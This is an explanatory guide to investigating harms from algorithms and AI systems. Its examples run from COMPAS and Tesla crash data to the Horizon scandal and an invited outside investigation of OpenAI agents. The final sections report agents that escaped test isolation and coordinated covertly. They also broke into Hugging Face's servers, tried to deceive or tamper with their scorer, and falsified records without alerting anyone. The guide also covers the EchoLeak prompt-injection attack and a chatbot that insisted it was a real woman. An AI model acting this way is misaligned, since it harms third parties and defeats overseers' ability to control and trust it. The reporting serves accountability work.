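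That is a small sample for comparing error rates. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more, in either direction, about one time in 13. The pilot is good evidence that Amsterdam had not shown its model to be fair, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women in particular.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The reporters also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants. The city's extensive checks had missed this because, Amsterdam said, it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

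### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between Amsterdam's measures was familiar from a 2016 American dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained scores under Florida's records law from Broward County, where judges used them to help decide whom to release before trial. It matched the scores to public arrest records to see who had been arrested again within two years.

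ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that both kinds of error COMPAS made worked against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were unbiased because they predicted reoffending equally well for both races. ProPublica's own data largely supported the claim about prediction. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could interpret such a score in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica accepted this point but stood by its finding about the errors.

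Northpointe also found mistakes in the analysis, but ProPublica conceded only a trivial one. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted that four of 10,985 records in one calculation had overlapping dates, and said that removing them would not change the result. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a more important error. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. This distorted the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, the measure Northpointe preferred. It did not affect the error rates ProPublica had emphasised, because it calculated those separately for people who reoffended and people who did not.

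Even perfect data would not have ended the argument, because a tool generally cannot satisfy both sides if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who later reviewed the Rotterdam tests, proved this, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a closely related result.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 300 people in A and 240 in B. Suppose also that its flags are equally reliable, so that 60% of the people flagged in each group will reoffend. The tool must then flag 500 people in A and 400 in B, including 200 false alarms in A and 160 in B. Group A has 500 people who will not reoffend and group B has 600, so the false alarm rate is 40% in A and about 27% in B.

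The same reasoning gives a general formula. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *FNR* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, then the false positive rate is

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different values of *p*, they must have different false positive rates, unless the tool makes no false alarms. A designer can lower the false positive rate in group A to 27% and keep its flags equally reliable, but only by catching about 40% of its reoffenders instead of 60%, which replaces one inequality with another.

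ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on every score and every arrest and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair, because they disputed which error matters more. More data could not settle that. ProPublica's concern seems more important if the question is whom wrong predictions harm, since an innocent person in jail is not helped by a score that is equally reliable for everyone. Northpointe's measure matters more to a judge deciding how much to trust a score. Both measures also relied on arrest records. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, those records overstate how often Black people reoffend, and neither measure would reveal it.

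A newsroom that reports that a system is biased should name its measure of bias, explain why it chose it, and publish the four basic counts for each group: correct flags, false alarms, correct passes and misses. ProPublica published these counts, so its critics could calculate the measures they preferred. Lighthouse Reports also published them for Amsterdam.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A leaked policy raises a different problem because it describes what people decided, not what a system did. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. It permitted a chatbot to "engage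 a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Authentication was easy in this case because Meta confirmed the document was genuine. The company said it had removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which makes it hard to call them a drafting error. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

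The document proves that Meta had written rules permitting such conversations and is good evidence of who was responsible for those rules, but it does not prove that a chatbot ever had such a conversation with a child. A model learns from training examples and feedback, so it may refuse something its developer's rules permit, or do something they forbid. For the same reason, a company cannot disprove a complaint by producing a strict policy. The standards included a caution that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal, and they contained no count of how often any reply occurred.

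Tests supplied some of the missing evidence. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the testing manufactured, but the tests still showed that the chatbots could produce such replies. The results are less surprising given the standards, which allowed at least some romantic conversation with children.

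Reuters also had the transcript of a conversation between "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona, and Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments. He died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Billie". In the transcript, which his family gave to Reuters, the chatbot insisted that it was a real woman and supplied an address. Meta's standards did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting.

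## Getting the logs and knowing what they prove

Thongbue Wongbandue's family could give Reuters his messages with "Big sis Billie", but not Meta's records of the exchange. An investigator has only a few ways to get a company's records.

### Seven records and where to find them

The records below could settle many disputes about what an AI system did. The retention periods reflect common practice rather than legal minimums, and companies change them.

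| Record | Who usually has it | How long it usually lasts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversation | The user and the company | Until the user deletes it, then often about 30 days on the company's servers | What the user asked and how the system replied |
| System instructions (text the developer adds to every conversation) | The company that built the product; a few publish theirs | No standard period | Whether the company told the system to behave that way |
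| Tool calls | Whoever runs the agent, sometimes the user | Often about 30 days | What the agent tried to do, and what it had read first |
| Model version | The developer, and any company that builds on the model | No standard period | Whether a later test used the same system |
| Safety filter results | The company | Often longer if the filter flagged something | Whether an automated check flagged the exchange, and when |
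| Chain of thought | The developer; users may see a summary | Usually as long as the model's other output | Whether the model wrote out a plan or a misunderstanding before it acted |
| Deployment settings, such as the randomness and the tools allowed | The company or its business customer | No standard period | What the system was able to do, and how closely someone could recreate the run |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers "zero data retention", which meant storing nothing by default. Short retention protects privacy, but if a safety filter misses a dangerous exchange, the company has no reason to keep it, so the evidence of the filter's failure may disappear within weeks.

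The paper sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors, such as training data and system instructions, are present every time someone uses the system. Contextual factors, such as a web page containing malicious text, belong to a particular task. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The paper uses this term without assuming that an AI system thinks as a person does. User prompts and web pages mainly provide evidence about contextual factors, and system instructions mainly provide evidence about system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can provide evidence about all three groups.

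The EchoLeak vulnerability, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why an investigator might need several of these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information, without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but its public advisory did not explain why Copilot had followed the instructions. Copilot may have mistaken them for a request from the user, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Its chain of thought might show which happened, and Microsoft's documentation of its filters might explain why they did not stop the email.

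Sometimes a single record explains most of what happened. In May 2025, the Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in Grok's system instructions. In other cases, even the company cannot be sure of the cause. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

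In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. If the matching action follows, such a plan is good evidence of why the system acted. An innocent chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because models do not always write down the reasoning that produces their answers, and researchers have found that penalising a model for plans to cheat can teach it to hide them.

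### What users can request

With the user's consent, any investigator can use an account export, but it usually leaves out the system instructions and filter results.

In the European Union, people can also request a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. The reply should include the data the company has stored about the user, possibly including a record that a filter flagged the account. People can also ask about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud used this right. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in the dismissals was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

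A tribunal or newsroom has no such right to other people's data, but it can help many users make requests and collect the replies. The GDPR does not cover people who have died, although some countries give relatives their own rights. This is a serious limitation because many of the gravest allegations against chatbots involve a death.

The right of access may also become narrower. The European Commission's first draft of its changes, from November 2025, would let companies refuse requests that abused the right for purposes other than data protection. A company might use that rule against a worker who wanted evidence for a dismissal claim, or against a user helping a journalist. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study's conclusion that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

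### Recovering data from a device: Benavides v. Tesla

A company cannot withhold a record that an investigator can recover from a device someone else holds. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside the Tahoe with her.

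Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not exist. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* noted that automatic deletion after an upload was standard practice at the time. The missing local copy was therefore not in itself a sign of a cover-up.

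Deleting a file often removes only the computer's reference to it and leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following on X for recovering data from damaged Teslas. They met him in a Starbucks near Miami airport, where he opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage on his laptop. FlowingData (2025), quoting The Washington Post, reports that within minutes he found the crucial data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

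A forensic copy reproduces everything on a storage device, including deleted material. Because the hacker worked on a copy, other specialists could repeat his search, and the court did not have to rely on an anonymous man's word. Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who reconstructs accidents, gave evidence that the car had received an acknowledgement from Tesla before deleting the file.

This was very strong evidence that the data had reached Tesla. It did not prove that the people who answered the plaintiffs' requests knew this, because a large company can lose track of a file on its own servers. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs also argued that the data and video showed Autopilot detecting the Tahoe without warning McGee. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. Both accounts of the crash could be true, and no crash file could show whether Tesla should have prevented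 drivers from using Autopilot on small roads.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% liable and returned a verdict of about $243 million against the company. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to The American Bazaar. Before the trial, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister had turned down "a lot of money" in confidential settlement offers. They told The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, that they wanted the public to know how Tesla had deceived them. A confidential settlement could easily have kept the dispute over the data out of public view.

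The Star's *Your Tesla could explain why it crashed* (2020) described how owners had struggled for years to get Autopilot data. Anyone hoping to recover data from a car must first keep the car from being scrapped. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised owners to tell their insurers to hold a wrecked car until someone has established what happened.

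Recovering data from a user's device is less useful for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, but an agent on the user's computer can leave files, browser history and a list of commands. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris left such an agent running, and it made changes that stopped a computer from working. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude, but its commands passed through software that Shlegeris controlled, so he could examine them without asking Anthropic.

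### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives some researchers a right to companies' internal data. Article 40(4) covers research into "systemic risks", meaning harms that a very large service could cause across society. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the company a formal request. They must show that they need the data and may use it only for the research they described. The company can suggest how to provide access, but the regulator decides under the EU's detailed rules.

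The process has been slow. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is one team's account of applying for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot on this kind of access. After about 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, told the team that its application had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its research status and independence from commercial interests. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data.

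AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, applied in the first week for Google data on how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI-written search summaries. In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this research.

ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million EU users, and that it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

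Article 40 therefore suits a non-profit research group that wants to know how often a service produces a given kind of harmful output. A commercial newsroom would struggle to meet the independence requirement, and a people's tribunal could not use the procedure to obtain one dead user's chats for a verdict. Article 40(12) separately lets researchers, including those at non-profits, access publicly accessible data without vetting, but that does not include private conversations.

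### Court disclosure: 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Unlike a non-state investigator, a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to order disclosure. The New York Times and other news organisations allege that OpenAI infringed their copyright and that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI accused the Times of manipulating its evidence. The parties needed other people's conversations with ChatGPT to establish how often it had reproduced articles in ordinary use.

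On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to start preserving output logs that it would otherwise delete. Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case* quotes her instruction. Wang later ordered the company to disclose 20 million conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* says she considered them relevant to both the copyright claims and OpenAI's accusation. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded business and education accounts, and customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

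OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the news organisations and hand over only those. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Stein also rejected OpenAI's privacy objection. Wang's decision makes statistical sense because a search for a newspaper's name could miss a copied paragraph that did not name the paper, and nobody can calculate a rate of copying without the conversations in which nothing was copied.

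A sample of 20 million conversations can reveal quite rare events. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation per million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below about one in 6.7 million, at the 95% confidence level. That would still allow up to about 150 cases in a billion conversations.

But the random sample could include only logs that survived, not everything ChatGPT wrote. Wang's preservation order came after the whole sampled period, so conversations that OpenAI had already deleted were missing. Suppose users had deleted half of the conversations containing a copied article and a tenth of the others. The share of surviving conversations containing a copied article would then be a little over half the true share.

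In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they could show what ChatGPT did without the filter.

The Times got access to these records as a plaintiff. A protective order may keep its reporters from using material that its lawyers hold. Other groups have to wait for material to appear in judgments, public exhibits and testimony. That material can be valuable, but the parties choose it to win the case, and it may not cover what an outside investigator needs to know.

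### The logs European law will require

The EU AI Act will require companies to build automatic logging into high-risk AI systems. These include some systems used for hiring, policing and deciding on welfare benefits, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Under *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. For some biometric identification systems, they must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. That minimum would help someone challenge a false match, but it leaves out inputs that led to no match, which an investigator would need to work out how often the system missed people.

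Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty, according to the appliedAI Institute. Six months can be too short. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them before anyone knew they mattered. These duties might not have covered ChatGPT anyway, because a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

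They also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, companies and agencies must make high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

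Only public authorities can demand the logs under these rules. The same regulation lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to retain data and provide access to certain systems. The office supervises systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to submit to an investigation.

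A non-state group can submit a complaint and ask the office to order a company to keep its records. Asking early matters because an order cannot bring back logs the company has already deleted. But the group has no right to see what the office collects. The office may use that information only for the purposes of the Act, though it must publish the main content of any decision that finds a violation or accepts binding commitments.

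Companies sometimes give records to outsiders voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it provided transcripts to METR. An investigator who relies on voluntary access needs to know what happens if the company stops cooperating, as the British Post Office did over several years.

### Second Sight and the Horizon scandal

Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, is an accounting system, not an AI system. It recorded sales and cash in branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and fraud based on Horizon's faulty data, according to the BBC's *Post Office sabotaged Horizon probe, says investigator*.

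In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate the sub-postmasters' complaints. The firm's directors, Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson, published an interim report on July 8, 2013. They wrote that they had "so far found no evidence" of system-wide problems with the Horizon software, but they also disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office later quoted the "no evidence" finding in Horizon's defence. The finding was true, but it covered only what two investigators had found in the records available to them, not everything that was wrong with Horizon.

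Second Sight wanted the Post Office's full legal files and staff emails that might show whether Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. Henderson later told a public inquiry that the Post Office ignored requests for documents or took far too long to answer them. He also said it withheld documents under unjustified claims of legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. The Post Office dismissed the firm in March 2015.

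Second Sight delivered its final report that April, according to Henderson's *Witness Statement*. The report was far more critical than the first, and the Post Office did not put it on its website at the time. Post Office Scandal, a journalist's blog funded by readers' donations, later made it available in *Second Sight's final report*. According to the blog, the Post Office had published the interim report but removed it several years later. Second Sight could describe suspicious patterns in individual cases, but it lacked the internal records that would have shown how often the software was to blame.

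Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and more than 500 others then sued. The court-ordered disclosure included Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. A former Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about remote access. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into those accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

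Courts began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024. The BBC put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 900. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry, published the first volume of its conclusions, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. The inquiry could compel evidence but still had difficulty getting documents. At the start of its second phase, victims' lawyers accused the Post Office of failing to provide thousands of documents and asked for a delay. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry restarts with call for a pause* reported that the inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, refused the delay but said he would use all his powers to obtain the records.

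Fraser's ruling came more than four years after Second Sight's dismissal. Second Sight had been right to suspect the software, but proving it took a court that could order disclosure and claimants who could pay for a long case. An investigator in the same position should publish a list of the records it requested but did not receive, and state next to each finding which of those records could change it.

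### Why a log is not proof by itself

The Horizon prosecutions also show how a log can mislead people who have full access to it. A branch's records could accurately preserve a shortfall Horizon had calculated even though no money was missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and sub-postmasters could hardly request error records they did not know existed.

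An AI agent's log might show that the agent reported "payment complete". This proves that the agent produced those words, but not that a bank moved any money. The investigator should check the bank's records, which the agent could not have written.

Logs also have gaps. An agent that uses a browser may leave only snapshots of the pages it saw, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that these might not show whether someone accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. A missing entry is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the system would have recorded it. An investigator can test this by looking in the log for an event known from another source, such as a warning that a user photographed. If that warning isn't there, the absence of other warnings is only weak evidence that they never appeared.

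Even a complete log can mislead if its holder chooses which parts to release. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving vehicles, said of Tesla's public statements after crashes that "summaries and spin" would be much less credible in court than raw data that others could evaluate (Stanford CIS, *Tesla's data collection may help it deflect Autopilot liability*). An investigator should ask for every entry from a fixed period, not just those the company considers relevant. If privacy concerns prevent that, the company should at least disclose the search it ran and how many entries it left out.

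Times in logs can be missing or wrong, and who could have prevented the harm often depends on the order of events. Suppose a safety filter's log shows a warning at 14:02:10, and the chatbot's log shows a dangerous reply at 14:02:40. If both clocks were right, the company had 30 seconds to block the reply. But if the filter's clock was 45 seconds slow, the warning came at 14:02:55, 15 seconds after the reply. Different time zones can cause larger errors of the same kind. An investigator should find an event that appears in both logs and use it to align the clocks.

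Software can also change its own records without anyone intending to deceive. Some agents replace the early part of a long run with a summary to save space, so a later reader sees the summary instead of the original instruction. A saved chat may contain only the last of several replies to the same prompt. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit the folder that contains its log. Tesla's car deleted its crash file automatically.

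### What tamper-evident logging would add

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes. The usual method links the entries with hashes. The software calculates a hash of the first entry, then combines that hash with the second entry and hashes the result, and so on:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, hash 500 and every later hash no longer match.

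A company that controls the log could change an entry and recalculate all the hashes, so it would have to deposit the latest hash with an outsider regularly, perhaps every minute. The outsider would not see anyone's conversation. The company could still change entries added since the last deposit without being detected, so frequent deposits matter.

With a tree of hashes, a judge or journalist could also check that one user's conversation is in the log without seeing any of the others. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is among about a million, the company needs to reveal only that entry and 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Google and other browser makers already use such a system, Certificate Transparency, to detect false security certificates for websites.

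A company can delete private data and still keep a tamper-evident log. It could erase a conversation and keep its hash, which would show that an entry had existed without revealing what it contained. It would need to add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "flagged: yes" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

Hashing would have helped in the Tesla case if the company had given each car owner a signed receipt containing the hash of any crash file it received. The plaintiffs could then have proved the upload without finding a hacker. Hashing would have helped less with Horizon, because a hash chain would have preserved a false shortfall just as it would a real one, although each user's digital signature on their transactions could have shown which ones came from Fujitsu staff. Hashing also cannot reveal an event that the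 software never recorded, or force a company to disclose anything.

For chatbots, the most useful version for non-state investigators would be a receipt that the company signs and sends to the user with each reply. It could cover the prompt, the reply, the time and the model version. A user could give the conversation and its receipts to a journalist, who could check them against the company's public key, a published number for verifying its signatures. This would solve much of the problem with screenshots, and the journalist would not need the company's cooperation after the incident. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events, but it does not mention any way for outsiders to check that the records have not been changed.

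## Investigating inside a company at its invitation

A company that invites investigators in can show them records that leaks and user exports are unlikely to contain, including its models' unedited reasoning. It can also decide what they investigate, how long they stay and what they may publish. The most detailed published example concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

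OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and then a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

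### The terms

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an evaluation organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt was under contract to METR. The three published their terms and findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

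They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI added the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. In that post, METR also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three questions, along with the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation.

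OpenAI also chose the date range, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software-installation system on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. They would have struggled to do the work without it.

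By agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. Their private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The brackets show readers where they are relying on the investigators' interpretation of an agent's words. OpenAI's other comments led the investigators to correct the report and to change its structure, emphasis and tone, but readers cannot see the effect of those comments.

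### What the agents did, and why

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and full chain of thought, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off.

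The evidence that the agents coordinated is strong, because they did so through messages that the investigators could often match to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent called itself PHASEONE[big], a name OpenAI partly redacted. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing the test but might give the others useful information.

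Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also concluded from a paper on ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their later effort on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and label the reasons each agent gave. Most agents gave more than one.

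| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A task solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model classified about 60 of the 100 agents as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other runs. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels therefore suggest that most of these agents, but not necessarily all, were looking mainly for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents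 could have passed with the flags they already had.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Only three to six agents appear to have considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records the agents had falsified.

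The evidence also suggests that the test contributed to the behaviour. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the agents had discussed tasks without regard to difficulty, the figure would have been about 22%. The association is strong, but nobody has published an experiment in which the same model attempted only solvable tasks.

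### Tracing 100 messages

An investigator who depends on a company for transcripts needs to know how many are missing. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more after they asked. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website. Such a search can miss agents that helped in ways nobody thought to look for.

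The investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete, since a complete set should contain the action that produced each message. They picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI model look for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the model traced only three of those. OpenAI later traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors its search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

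The investigators had told OpenAI they were willing to publish with an incomplete set if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI had at first preferred this because collecting more data would take time. After the test, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set included every ExploitGym run by the two models between July 7 and 13 that mentioned the main board.

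They repeated the test with a new random sample. The AI model traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and could not find an author for one. For the rest, it found the likely author but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early. There are six of these messages according to the report's text but seven according to a table, which would bring the total to 101, so one of the table's entries must be wrong.

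From this, the investigators concluded that the agents in their set had written "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. If one message in a sample of 100 has no known author, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a known author runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. For the 93 messages traced to an exact action, the interval is about 86% to 97%. Either way, the new set was far more complete than the old one.

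The test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the main board, because that agent would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators searched for other channels and found some, but these seemed to carry a small minority of the communication. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

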